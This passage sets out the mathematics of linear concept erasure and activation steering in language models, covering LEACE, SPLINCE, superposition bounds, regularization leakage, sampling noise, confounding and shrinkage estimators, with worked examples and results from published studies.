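An affine edit Ph + b multiplies the covariance between the activation h and the label by P, so it erases the concept if and only if P maps that covariance to zero. For a yes-or-no concept, the covariance is a multiple of the mean difference v, so the condition is Pv = 0.

Many matrices satisfy this condition. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the activations least on average. For a yes-or-no concept and an invertible Σ, it replaces h with

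h − v × [vᵀΣ⁻¹(h − h̄) / (vᵀΣ⁻¹v)]

where h̄ is the average activation. The vector Σ⁻¹v is, up to scale, the readout that predicts the label with the least squared error. The numerator of the fraction is therefore a multiple of the Wiener estimate of the concept, and v is the activation pattern that goes with it. So LEACE predicts the whole activation from the concept's Wiener estimate and subtracts the prediction. The remainder is uncorrelated with the estimate, which makes it uncorrelated with the concept too.

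Belrose and colleagues also derive a version of LEACE for cases where the true label of each text is known. It subtracts the part of the activation that the label predicts, and so makes a smaller edit. Without labels, noise in the estimate of the concept adds unnecessary change to the activation. Comparing the two formulas shows that if the best linear probe explains half the variance of the label, LEACE without labels makes twice the mean squared change.

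### Why the projection is oblique

LEACE is a projection, since applying it twice gives the same result as applying it once, but it is generally not an orthogonal one. Earlier erasure methods used orthogonal projections because these send each point to the nearest point of a given subspace. However, erasure only requires P to send v to zero and does not specify which subspace P should map other vectors to.

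In a small example from Belrose and colleagues, the first coordinate of an activation is x and the second is x + z, where z is the concept to erase. The variables x and z are independent, and each is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The activation's covariance with z points along the second axis, so an orthogonal projection sets the second coordinate to zero, which removes z but also the copy of x. LEACE instead sets the second coordinate to x, which is known from the first. The mean squared change is 2 for the orthogonal projection and 1 for LEACE. After LEACE, later layers can still use the value of x in the second coordinate.

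For a push, the best vector depended on the perturbation cost. The best erasure does not: LEACE minimizes every quadratic cost at once. In suitable coordinates, any such cost is a weighted sum of squared changes, one per coordinate. Since each row of P can be chosen separately, the best edit minimizes every term of the sum on its own, whatever its weight. (A push cannot do this, because its coordinates must add up to a single required change in the score.)

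Many steering tools erase a concept by projecting out the mean difference. In *MidSteer*, Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) prove that this matches LEACE when activations have zero mean and identity covariance. Real activations are far from meeting these conditions, so the orthogonal projection usually does more damage than LEACE.

Oblique projections can lengthen some activations. When Belrose and colleagues first applied LEACE at every layer, the activations in some models grew until the computation failed. They solved this by mixing in just enough of the orthogonal projection to keep the total variance from rising.

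### The limit on what erasure can keep

Even the smallest edit that erases a concept makes correlated concepts harder to predict linearly, and standard regression theory gives the minimum loss. Let z be the erased concept and y a second concept, let ẑ and ŷ be their Wiener estimates from the original activations, and let corr be the correlation between ẑ and ŷ. After any affine erasure of z, a linear probe can explain at most 1 − corr² times the variance in y that a linear probe could explain before the edit.

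The proof has three steps.

1. Any linear score of the edited activation is also a linear score of the original activation. Call it t. Because the edit erases z, t is uncorrelated with z. By the orthogonality principle, the error z − ẑ is uncorrelated with every entry of h, and hence with t. So t is uncorrelated with ẑ as well.
2. Split ŷ into a multiple of ẑ and a remainder e that is uncorrelated with ẑ. The variance of e is 1 − corr² times the variance of ŷ.
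3. The covariance of t with y equals its covariance with ŷ, again by the orthogonality principle. Since t is uncorrelated with ẑ, this equals its covariance with e. The best t can do is to be proportional to e, in which case it explains an amount of variance equal to the variance of e.

LEACE reaches this limit because it leaves e unchanged. Any erasure that sends only v to zero also reaches it. An edit that also deletes other directions might not reach it.

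In the toy reviews, the erased concept is sentiment, and its Wiener estimate is proportional to the first coordinate. Formality is the second coordinate, so a probe explains all of its variance of 1.5 before the edit. The squared correlation between the two estimates is 5/6, so by the limit, a probe should explain at most one sixth of that variance after the edit.

LEACE sets every review's sentiment score to the average, 3, and subtracts half the amount by which the original sentiment score exceeded 3 from the review's formality score. The formality scores, which ran from 0 to 4, become 1.5 for half the reviews and 2.5 for the other half. Their variance falls to 0.25, one sixth of its original value. The reviews at (0, 1) and (6, 4) both move to (3, 2.5), so no later computation can separate them.

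The loss depends on the correlation between the two Wiener estimates, which can differ from the correlation between the labels. Two concepts that occur together no more often than chance can still have correlated estimates if the model represents them in directions that a linear probe cannot fully separate. Erasing several concepts causes at least as much loss as erasing any one of them, and corr² becomes the share of variance in ŷ that their estimates jointly explain.

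The loss can be small for real concepts. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from the representations of short biographies in BERT, an older language model, and tested how well a classifier could predict each person's profession. Accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and refitting the classifier after the erasure raised it to 78.1%. This suggests that most of what BERT encodes about a profession is not tied to gender, even though many professions employ far more of one gender than the other. It does not test the formula directly, because the experiment measured accuracy rather than explained variance.

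### What SPLINCE preserves

*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) proposes SPLINCE (also written SPLICE), a method for erasing one concept while protecting a chosen second concept. It projects the activations so that their covariance with the erased concept becomes zero and their covariance with the protected concept stays unchanged. Among the projections that do both, SPLINCE uses the one that changes the activations least.

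Preserving the covariance is consistent with the limit on erasure because covariance and explained variance are different quantities. Doubling a noisy score doubles its covariance with a concept without making the score more informative. SPLINCE similarly preserves the covariance by amplifying whatever survives the erasure.

When SPLINCE erases sentiment from the toy reviews and protects formality, it sends four reviews to (−2, −1) and the other four to (8, 5). The covariance between the new and original formality scores is 1.5, the same as before the edit. But the new score separates the same two groups of reviews as LEACE did and still explains one sixth of the original score's variance. The gap between the groups is 6, compared with 1 under LEACE.

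The amplification also makes the edit larger, again by an inflation factor. With one erased and one protected concept, the formulas imply that the mean squared change under SPLINCE is 1/(1 − corr²) times that under LEACE. In the example, it is 37.5 for SPLINCE and 6.25 for LEACE. The edited activations also lie outside the range of the original ones, whose first coordinate ran from 0 to 6.

A theorem in the same paper confirms that SPLINCE cannot recover lost information. If two projections send the same directions to zero, a linear classifier refitted without regularization makes identical predictions after either one. The projections can still have different effects on a classifier that stays fixed, as the later layers of a language model do when nobody retrains them after an edit. For a fixed readout vector, SPLINCE keeps the average difference in score between texts with and without the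 protected concept.

Holstege and colleagues tested this on sentences about people's jobs, such as one beginning with a plumber. They erased gender stereotypes from the last layer of three Llama models while protecting factual gender, as in "waitress", then measured how much each affected the odds that the model would continue with "he" instead of "she". All the erasure methods removed the influence of stereotypes. A one-unit rise in the stereotype score multiplied the odds by 3.6 to 4.0 before erasure and by 0.8 to 0.9 afterwards. The table gives the same multiplier for factual gender. SAL (spectral attribute removal) is an orthogonal projection that deletes the same directions as LEACE.

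| Model | No edit | SAL | LEACE | SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 15.7 | 5.9 | 12.1 | 24.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 20.2 | 4.8 | 16.3 | 33.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 19.0 | 3.5 | 7.7 | 13.4 |

SPLINCE kept much more of the factual effect than the other methods, but the effect grew in both Llama 2 models and shrank in Llama 3. The method holds a covariance constant, but this multiplier also depends on how factual and stereotypical gender correlate across the sentences. Holstege and colleagues report that SPLINCE sometimes fails in middle layers. Engineers usually steer in those layers, so this limits its use for steering.

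### More concepts than dimensions

So far the engineer has had a short list of concepts to protect. Under superposition, a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so no edit can protect them all. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) explains why a model might represent concepts this way. If each concept is rarely active, the benefit of representing more of them can outweigh the harm from interference among them.

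In an example from *Math for AI safety* (2026), five concepts share a plane, with directions 72 degrees apart. If the first two are each active with strength one, the reading along the first concept's direction is 1.31 instead of 1, because the second concept contributes 0.31.

The Welch bound gives the least overlap that any arrangement can have. For F directions of length one in d dimensions, with F greater than d, the largest cosine between any two, ignoring sign, is at least

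√[(F − d) / (d(F − 1))]

and the squared cosines over all ordered pairs add up to at least F(F − d)/d. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, sketch a short proof. Put all the inner products in an F × F matrix. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues add up to F. At most d of the eigenvalues can be nonzero, and their squares are smallest when they are equal, which makes the sum of squares at least F²/d. That sum equals the sum of all squared entries of the matrix, and subtracting the F diagonal entries leaves F(F − d)/d.

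Take 65,536 concepts in 4,096 dimensions. The largest overlap must be at least 0.015. For each concept, the squared overlaps with all the others add up to at least F/d − 1, or 15, on average. Random directions do nearly as well as the optimum on this total, since their typical overlap is 1/√4,096, or 0.0156. (Their largest overlap, out of two billion pairs, would be around 0.1.)

A pairwise overlap of 0.015 is small, but its effects add up over many concepts. If an engineer pushes along one concept's direction and later layers read every concept along its own direction, the squared changes in the other scores sum to 15 times the squared intended change. That total is the same as if fifteen other concepts had each moved by the full intended amount, but it is spread thinly over 65,535 concepts.

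Choosing the steering vectors more cleverly cannot bring the average total below 15. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) shows that the same lower bound holds even when the readout vectors and the directions are chosen separately, as long as each readout responds to its own direction with strength one. The bound therefore applies when the directions are steering vectors, each designed to move one concept by one unit.

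An engineer can sometimes do better for a single concept. Borobia and colleagues give the smallest total for concept i as 1/hᵢ − 1, where hᵢ is the concept's leverage, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how little it shares its directions with other concepts. A concept with leverage 1 has a dimension of its own, so an engineer can move it without side effects. But the leverages of all concepts add up to d, so if some are above the average of 1/16, others must be below it. At a leverage of 1/100, the smallest total is 99.

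Borobia and colleagues computed leverages for 40 released sets of directions. Most came from sparse autoencoders, networks trained to express each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. In every set, the least possible interference exceeded the theoretical minimum by 0.6% to 20%. Random directions came within 0.05% of that minimum, and autoencoders trained on a model with random weights stayed within 0.7%, so most of the excess seems to reflect what the models had learned. Researchers choose the size of the dictionary, so that size does not measure how many concepts a model has.

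Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, tried to reduce the interference by training. They penalized overlap among 65,536 directions of a sparse autoencoder inside Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and then adapted the model to the autoencoder. In one demonstration, they swapped the direction for "Mike" with one for the prefix "aqua" during a word problem. The model wrote about Aquaman and still got the right answer, 624. Accuracy on a standard set of maths problems did not fall as the penalty rose. Such training can even out the overlaps and remove the excess, but it cannot push the total below the Welch bound.

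### Sparse concepts and thresholds

The totals above apply when later layers read concepts linearly. A layer that ignores weak signals can avoid much of the interference. Shi and colleagues illustrate this with two concepts that share a single dimension. When active, one adds 1 to the activation and the other subtracts 1. Each is active independently with probability p. A linear readout can explain at most half the variance of either concept. The next layer could instead use a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, to read the first concept from the positive part of the activation and the second from the negative part. This readout is wrong only when both concepts are active, so at p = 0.01 it explains about 99% of the variance of each.

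With more concepts, a layer can subtract a small constant from every score before applying the ReLU. This sets weak interference to zero and reduces the scores of active concepts only slightly. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) proves that this method identifies the active concepts correctly as long as few enough are active. For well-arranged directions, the limit is of order √d in the worst case and d/log F for random combinations. Ignoring constant factors, the limits are 64 and about 370 when d is 4,096 and F is 65,536.

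When too many concepts are active, different combinations produce the same activation. In an example from the same paper, red, green and blue are three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. A dark red and a medium salmon then have the same activation, so no readout of any kind can distinguish them.

The number of dimensions a linear readout needs also depends on whether one considers typical or worst cases. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg et al., 2026) proves that for a single linear readout to work for every combination of k active concepts, the number of dimensions must grow almost as k². *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) shows that for a given input, a number proportional to k times the logarithm of the number of concepts is enough with high probability.

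If language models read concepts with thresholds, the side effects of steering should differ from the linear prediction in three ways.

- Inactive concepts should not respond to a weak push at all. Suppose a concept registers only when its score exceeds 0.3 of its usual strength. With an overlap of 0.015, the push would have to be 20 times the target's usual strength to set it off. With an overlap of 0.1, a push of 3 times the usual strength would be enough.
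- As the steering strength rises, more and more concepts should cross their thresholds, so side effects should appear suddenly instead of growing in proportion.
- Concepts that are already active in the text have passed their thresholds, so nothing filters out changes to their scores. Steering should disturb what the text is about more than what it is not about.

Thresholds also affect which steering vector is best. A push along one concept's own direction, at its usual strength, produces an activation that looks as if one more concept were active, and later layers often process such activations. A protected push subtracts small amounts of many other directions, and a mean difference can contain many concepts at once, so either may produce a combination that rarely occurs in ordinary text.

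### Forced, avoidable and needless side effects

A side effect is forced if every linear edit that reaches the goal causes it. For a push, a side effect on any particular neighbour is rarely forced, because that requires the target's readout vector to lie in the span of the protected ones, as with the toy concept whose readout vector was (3, 0). For erasure, some loss is forced whenever the two Wiener estimates are correlated. At a correlation of 0.9, an engineer can raise one concept without changing the other, but erasing the first destroys at least 81% of the linearly readable variance in the second. If the aim is only to make a model behave less toxically, a push risks less of this damage than erasure.

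An engineer can avoid other side effects, but this can increase the perturbation cost. The inflation factor is 1/(1 − R²) for a push and 1/(1 − corr²) for SPLINCE. The engineer must also know which concepts to protect and have accurate readout vectors for them. Whether avoiding the side effects is worthwhile depends on how the perturbation cost is defined. In the toy reviews, holding formality still adds nothing to the cost if harm depends on ordinary length, but makes it six times as large if the cost matrix is Σ⁻¹.

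A side effect is needless if another edit reaches the same goal without it and is no worse in other ways. Belrose and colleagues measured something close to this when they erased parts of speech, such as noun and verb, at every layer of several language models. The table shows how many bits the models then needed to encode each byte of text, so lower is better. The random erasure deletes as many directions as the concept occupies, chosen at random.

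| Model | No edit | Random erasure | LEACE | SAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 |

LEACE and SAL both make parts of speech undetectable to a linear probe, but LEACE increased LLaMA 7B's prediction loss by 1.04 bits and SAL increased it by 2.55. After SAL, the model predicted text worse than one that uses only how common each token is, which needs 2.90 bits. At least 1.5 of the bits that SAL added were therefore unnecessary for the erasure. Part of this gap may come from SAL not restoring the average activation, which is easy to fix, and the rest from its orthogonal projection. The bits that LEACE added are harder to classify as necessary or unnecessary, because they combine the loss of grammar, which a language model needs to predict text, with damage to whatever correlates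 with grammar.

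## What Tikhonov regularization and shrinkage predict

The formulas for filters, pushes and erasures assume that the engineer knows the mean difference v and the covariance matrix Σ exactly, but engineers estimate both from a few hundred texts, and errors in the estimates cause further side effects. Tikhonov regularization and shrinkage both reduce estimation error, but regularization also mixes correlated concepts into one another's readout vectors.

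### Filter factors

The Fisher discriminant and LEACE require the inverse of a covariance matrix. Inverting the matrix divides by the variance in each direction, so it magnifies errors most where activations hardly vary. If there are fewer texts than dimensions, some directions show no variance and the inverse does not exist.

Suppose we fit a readout vector r that predicts a concept's label y from centred activations. Tikhonov regularization adds a penalty on the length of r, so we minimize

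E(y − rᵀh)² + λ‖r‖²

Setting the gradient to zero gives (Σ + λI)r = E[hy], and therefore

r_λ = (Σ + λI)⁻¹E[hy]

For a yes-or-no concept, E[hy] is a multiple of v. Bandeira and colleagues show that Σ + λI has an inverse whenever λ is above zero, because uᵀΣu + λ‖u‖² is positive for every nonzero u.

Activations have variance s along an eigenvector of Σ with eigenvalue s. In that direction, the unregularized solution divides by s and the regularized one divides by s + λ. Regularization therefore keeps a fraction s/(s + λ), called the filter factor, of the unregularized component. With λ = 1, eigenvalues of 100, 1 and 0.01 have filter factors of 99%, 50% and 1%. Regularization multiplies each component's sampling variance by the square of its filter factor, so the variance in the last direction falls about 10,000-fold.

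The filter factor has the same form as the Wiener gain, with s as the signal variance and λ as the noise variance. Bandeira and colleagues prove that ridge regression is a Wiener filter applied separately to each direction if the true weights are equally likely to be large in any direction. If those weights have variance τ² and the label noise has variance σ², the best λ for n examples is σ²/(nτ²), so λ should shrink as n grows.

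### How regularization leaks one concept into another

Suppose the label equals rᵀh plus an error unrelated to h. Then E[hy] = Σr, and apart from sampling error the fitted readout is

r_λ = (Σ + λI)⁻¹Σr = Rr

Geophysicists call R the resolution matrix and use it when they infer the Earth's structure from indirect measurements, such as the travel times of earthquake waves. The entry in row i and column j is the share of the true weight j that appears in the estimate of weight i. *Spatial distribution of interstellar dust in the Sun vicinity* (2010), which maps dust clouds with the same mathematics, describes each estimated value as a weighted average of the true values around it, plus noise. A column of R shows how the estimate spreads out a single true value, and *A high-resolution discourse on seismic tomography* (2025) calls this column the point-spread function. The leakage disappears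 as the penalty goes to zero, because R then approaches the identity matrix, as *Space-Varying Iterative Restoration of 2-D Inversion Models Computed from Marine CSEM Data* (2022) notes.

In the toy reviews, the true sentiment readout is (1, 0). The table shows the average readout a regularized fit would produce and the effect of adding it to the activations.

| λ | Weight on first coordinate (sentiment) | Weight on second coordinate (formality) | Rise in formality per unit of sentiment |
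|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.50 |

The leaked weight first rises and then falls, because a heavy penalty shrinks every weight. The last column, which matters for steering, only rises. For large λ, R is approximately Σ/λ, so the fitted readout points along the activation pattern Σr, which here is the direction of the mean difference, (4, 2). Increasing regularization therefore gradually turns the readout vector toward the mean difference, and the side effects of adding it change accordingly.

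Leakage is worse for concepts that vary little. At λ = 1, the fitted readout for formality is (0.29, 0.31), whereas the true readout is (0, 1). Adding the fitted vector raises sentiment by 0.91 for each unit it raises formality. Adding the fitted sentiment readout raises formality by only 0.40 for each unit it raises sentiment. As λ grows, these ratios approach 1.67 and 0.5.

Engineers usually choose λ by cross-validation, which tests each candidate value on examples left out of the fit. This selects the readout that predicts best, even if steering with it has side effects. If sentiment and formality are also correlated in the left-out examples, a readout that mixes them loses little accuracy, so the cross-validation score barely reflects the leakage.

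If we replace Σ⁻¹ with (Σ + λI)⁻¹ in the LEACE formula, the edit still erases the concept, because it sends v to zero at every λ. As λ grows from 0, the edit moves from LEACE toward the orthogonal projection, and the mean squared change to the activations rises. In Belrose and colleagues' example with coordinates x and x + z, setting λ = 1 leaves x/2 in the second coordinate instead of x and raises the mean squared change from 1 to 1.25.

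### Sampling noise in a steering vector

The mean difference involves no inverse, but it is still an estimate. Suppose an engineer averages n independent examples of each class. Each average has a sampling covariance of Σ/n, if we ignore the small difference between the full and the within-class covariance. The errors of the two averages add, so the expected squared length of the estimate v̂ is

E‖v̂‖² = ‖v‖² + 2 tr(Σ)/n

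where tr(Σ), the trace, is the sum of the variances of all the coordinates.

Suppose d = 4,096, n = 100, every coordinate has variance one, and the true vector v has squared length 50. The noise adds 2 × 4,096/100 = 81.9 to the estimate's squared length, more than v contributes. In high dimensions the noise is nearly perpendicular to v, so the cosine between the estimate and v is about √(50/131.9), or 0.62.

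| Examples per class | Squared length of noise | Cosine with true vector | Cosine between two independent estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 328 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 82 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 400 | 20 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| 1,600 | 5 | 0.95 | 0.91 |

The last column is the square of the one before it. An engineer can therefore estimate the alignment without knowing the true vector by computing a mean difference from each of two separate sets of texts and taking the square root of the cosine between the two differences.

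Matched pairs reduce the noise because their texts share everything but the concept, so most of the variation cancels. If the two activations in a pair have a correlation of 0.9 in every coordinate, the noise variance falls by a factor of ten, and 100 pairs give an alignment of 0.93.

The noise also affects any single concept less than its total length suggests. It shifts another concept's score by a random amount whose standard deviation is √(2/n) times the score's own, or 0.14 standard deviations at n = 100 and α = 1. In the same units, the true vector moves the activation by about 7 standard deviations along its own direction. Sampling noise therefore acts like an added random vector, making many small changes in unpredictable directions that together make up much of the length of the push.

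Braun measured how quickly mean differences converge for 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat by comparing vectors from small subsets of 500 pairs with the vector from all 500. For most behaviours, the cosine between the two passed 0.9 at 100 pairs and 0.95 at 150. The overlap in data inflates this agreement, but probably only slightly. Under the noise model above, a cosine of 0.9 at 100 pairs implies a cosine with the true vector of about 0.87 at 100 pairs and about 0.94 at 250, the number Braun normally used. Behaviours whose vectors converged faster were also easier to steer. Noise seems too small to explain most of the steering failures at 250 pairs, and Braun attributes them to behaviours that no single direction approximates well.

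The formula also predicts that v̂ gets shorter as the number of examples grows. In the worked case, its typical length falls from 11.5 at n = 100 to 7.4 at n = 1,600. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that the raw difference between positive and negative activations shrank with more examples, while steering improved. For a vegan persona, vectors from small datasets worked best at low steering strengths, while those from larger datasets kept improving as the strength rose. We would expect this if noise makes up much of a small-sample vector. Because the vector is shorter when it comes from more data, the same α also gives a weaker push.

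### Confounding does not average out

Noise disappears with enough data, but a flaw in the choice of examples does not. Suppose the activation is a sum of contributions from separate concepts, and a second concept with direction a₂ appears in 80% of the positive examples and 30% of the negative ones. Its average contribution is 0.8a₂ in the first group and 0.3a₂ in the second. The mean difference is then

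v = a₁ + 0.5a₂

where a₁ is the target's direction. Collecting a million more examples in the same way would estimate this mixture more precisely. If a₂ is perpendicular to a₁ and twice as long, as the direction for a broad topic might be, half of the squared length of the steering vector belongs to the wrong concept. Comparing two independent estimates would not reveal the problem, because both contain it.

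Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, deliberately introduced a confound of this kind. They took ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark, and sorted the instructions into five topics. One dataset kept the natural mix of topics, while another of the same size drew about 90% of its examples from one topic. They computed each steering vector as the concept's average activation minus the average over all classes. With the skewed data, the vector had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the topic direction, so topic accounted for about 72% of its squared length. The AxBench score, which combines expression of the concept, fluency and relevance to the instruction, fell from 0.565 to 0.306.

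Subtracting the known topic direction from the skewed vector raised the score to 0.583, so the confound explains essentially all of the loss. Xenos and colleagues also tried a method that uses no topic labels. It keeps only the part of the steering vector that lies along directions in which the target's activations vary more than those of the other concepts. The score reached 0.543, and the cosine with the topic direction fell to 0.07. The method works here because topic also varies among the other concepts, so it would probably not remove a confound that occurs only with the target.

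Other confounds are harder to notice. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) examines vectors meant to help models judge whether one sentence contradicts another. On contradictory pairs, the models succeeded almost exactly when they output "contradiction" and failed when they output "entailment", so the mean difference between successes and failures mostly captures a preference for one label. Using the first principal component of the contrast instead did not help, as accuracy on true entailments fell to 44.2%. One proposed remedy is to balance successes and failures within each class so that the label direction cancels. The same problem occurs in image generation, where *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) shows that an age direction computed mostly from examples of old men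 also changes gender.

### What shrinking a steering vector can improve

Charles Stein showed in 1956 that one can improve on a plain average when estimating three or more quantities at once, and in 1961 he and Willard James gave a formula for doing so. Halme, Veeravalli and Koivunen (2024), in *Quickest Change Detection for Multiple Data Streams Using the James-Stein Estimator*, state the theorem. Suppose x is a measurement of an unknown vector θ with K entries, and each entry has independent, normally distributed noise of known variance s². If K is at least 3, the estimator

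[1 − (K − 2)s²/‖x‖²] x

has a smaller expected squared error than x itself, whatever θ is. The same holds if we shrink toward any other fixed point instead of zero.

In the worked case with n = 100, each entry of v̂ has a noise variance of 0.02, and the formula multiplies v̂ by about 0.38. The expected squared error falls from 82 to 31. But this does not improve steering, because multiplying a vector by a number does not change its direction. The alignment stays at 0.62, and the ratio of intended to unintended movement stays the same at every setting of α. An engineer who raised α to restore the intended effect would undo the shrinkage.

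Shrinkage can also lower the total error while making the estimate of one component much worse, a drawback that Bradley Efron and Carl Morris studied in the 1970s. Here that component is the one along v, which the engineer wants. Shrinkage reduces its estimate from about 7.1 to about 2.7 and raises its expected squared error from 0.02 to 19. The total error falls only because the estimates of the other 4,095 components improve. This matters when an edit uses the length of v directly, as when an engineer sets α = 1 to move one class average onto the other. With the shrunken vector, the average activation would move only 38% of the intended distance.

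Shrinkage can improve the direction if it pulls the estimate toward something other than zero. *Entropy inference and the James-Stein estimator* (Hausser and Strimmer, 2008) describes shrinkage in general as a weighted average of a noisy estimate and a simpler, more stable target. The weight is set from the data. The target gets more weight the noisier the estimate is and the closer it lies to the target. In steering, the target could be the average vector for several related behaviours. If this target has the same length as the true vector and a cosine of 0.6 with it, combining it in the best proportions with the noisy estimate from the worked case gives an alignment of 0.73, which is better than either vector alone.

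Shrinkage improves the angle of an estimate only if its target contains information about the true direction. Shkolnik (2021), in *James-Stein estimation of the first principal component*, shrinks the entries of an estimated direction toward their average. As the number of dimensions grows, this brings the estimate closer in angle to the true direction, except when the true entries average to zero, because shrinking toward zero only rescales the estimate. An activation's coordinates have no natural common value, so this target would probably do little for steering vectors.

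Another option is to shrink some directions more than others. Suppose there are 100 examples and the true vector lies within a known subspace of 400 dimensions. Discarding the part of the estimate outside that subspace reduces the squared length of the noise from 82 to 8 and raises the alignment from 0.62 to 0.93. If the subspace contains only 80% of the true vector's squared length, the alignment still rises to 0.82. With 1,600 examples, the full estimate already has an alignment of 0.95, and the same projection would lower it to about 0.89. *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering* (2025) reports higher steering success after filtering concept vectors with a sparse autoencoder, possibly because the filtering removes noise in this way.

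### Shrinking the covariance matrix

The largest eigenvalues of an estimated covariance matrix come out too large and the smallest too small. Suppose the true variance is one in each of 4,096 directions and we estimate Σ from 8,192 texts. According to random matrix theory, the estimated eigenvalues will range from about 0.09 to 2.9. The inverse would then weight some directions more than 30 times as heavily as others, when it should weight them all equally. Even if we knew v perfectly, Σ̂⁻¹v would have a cosine of only √(1 − 4,096/8,192), or 0.71, with the correct direction. Raising the cosine to 0.95 would take about 41,000 texts.

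Olivier Ledoit and Michael Wolf proposed a remedy in 2004. They average the estimated matrix with a multiple of the identity, using

(1 − a)Σ̂ + a m I

where m is the average eigenvalue and the data determine the weight a. This pulls every eigenvalue toward m. Apart from an overall factor, it is Tikhonov regularization with λ = am/(1 − a), so it causes the same leakage. In the toy reviews, m is 3.25. Shrinking a fifth of the way, with a = 0.2, corresponds to λ = 0.81, and adding the resulting sentiment readout raises formality by 0.38 per unit of sentiment.

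A later version by Ledoit and Wolf adjusts each eigenvalue separately, so it can flatten large, well-estimated eigenvalues less than a single λ would. It leaves the eigenvectors unchanged, so it cannot correct errors in their directions. Both versions are designed to keep the total error in the covariance matrix small. As with James–Stein, a small total error does not guarantee a good estimate of the particular covariance between the target and the concept an engineer wants to leave alone.

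### Whitening and the bias toward high-variance features

The most direct recent evidence on these predictions comes from linear probes. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, argue that a ridge penalty makes probes rely more on features with high variance. A probe needs a weight of 1/√s to produce a score with variance one from a direction with eigenvalue s, and the penalty on that weight is λ/s. The penalty is 0.01λ for an eigenvalue of 100 and 100λ for an eigenvalue of 0.01. If two features predict the label equally well, the probe relies mainly on the one with more variance. This remains true even as λ goes to zero when a linear classifier can separate the training examples perfectly.

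Their solution is to whiten the activations before fitting the probe, which means transforming them to have variance one in every direction and no correlations. The penalty then treats all directions equally. For a probe fitted by least squares, the penalty in the original coordinates becomes λrᵀΣr, the solution becomes Σ⁻¹E[hy]/(1 + λ), and the resolution matrix becomes the identity divided by 1 + λ. All leakage therefore disappears, and λ only rescales the readout. But the penalty no longer suppresses noise in low-variance directions, so the probe depends on a good covariance estimate. Holstege and colleagues use the later Ledoit–Wolf estimator to estimate the covariance.

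The first test of whitening was a simulation with 1,000 training examples. One feature, the core, always followed the label closely. A second feature, five times as large in scale, followed an attribute that agreed with the label in 90% of training examples but only half of test examples. The remaining features were pure noise. As the number of noise features grew, an ordinary probe did worse and worse because it relied on the attribute and used the noise features to fit the training examples where the attribute disagreed with the label. With whitening, accuracy was nearly perfect when there were fewer noise features than training examples, and stayed well above the ordinary probe's when there were more. Whitening with the unadjusted sample covariance failed when the number of noise features was about equal to the number of training examples, because the covariance matrix was then nearly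 singular.

The simulation also shows how adding a readout vector differs from adding a mean difference. Holstege and colleagues derive the weights that a whitened probe approaches in large samples. For the simulation's settings, their formula gives 0.97 for the core feature and 0.004 for the spurious one, which are the ordinary least-squares weights. The mean difference is proportional to (1, 4), because the attribute's average differs by 0.8 times as much as the label's and its scale is five times as large. A heavy ridge penalty would turn the readout toward that direction. Adding the whitened readout would therefore move almost only the core feature, while adding the mean difference would mainly move the spurious one. This result depends on the 10% of examples where the attribute disagrees with the label. If the two always agreed, least squares would rely equally on both features, after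 adjusting for their scales.

The results on real data were mixed. Holstege and colleagues fitted probes to the last layer of networks trained on three standard tests of spurious correlation, and measured accuracy on the group of examples where the probe did worst. In Waterbirds, the probe must tell waterbirds from landbirds, and only 56 of 4,795 training images show a waterbird on a land background. Whitening raised worst-group accuracy there by 13.5 percentage points over no preprocessing, and by 23.6 points over standardization, which rescales each coordinate but leaves correlations in place. Whitening also helped significantly on CelebA, where the probe must recognize blond hair and the spurious attribute is gender.

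On MultiNLI, the only language benchmark, whitening made the probe rely on lower-variance features but did not significantly change its worst-group accuracy. The task is to judge how two sentences relate, and negation words are the spurious cue. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation may not be a high-variance feature and may be needed for the task. Whitening also added little to methods that already correct for spurious correlations, apart from some gains on Waterbirds, and one combination lowered MultiNLI accuracy by 0.8 points.

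These results support the claim that ridge penalties favour high-variance features, but whitening helps only when those features are the misleading ones. The experiments measured classification rather than steering, so they do not show that adding a whitened readout to a language model's activations would cause fewer side effects.

### Predictions for steering experiments

These results imply that computing a steering vector from more data should remove some side effects and leave others. An experimenter could tell the two kinds apart by computing two steering vectors from separate sets of n texts and comparing their effects on many behaviours. Changes due to sampling noise should have opposite signs for the two vectors about half the time, and should shrink roughly in proportion to 1/√n. Changes due to confounding or to overlap between readout vectors should have the same sign for both vectors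 and persist as n grows. Recomputing the vectors from balanced examples should then remove the changes due to confounding but not those due to overlap.

Steering with readouts fitted at increasing λ should also gradually change the side effects from those of the unregularized readout to those of the mean difference, if α is adjusted so that the target score always rises by the same amount. When the training texts contain a planted confound, steering should change the confound's score more as λ rises, and least with a whitened readout. The effect should be strongest when the confounding concept has much more variance than the target.

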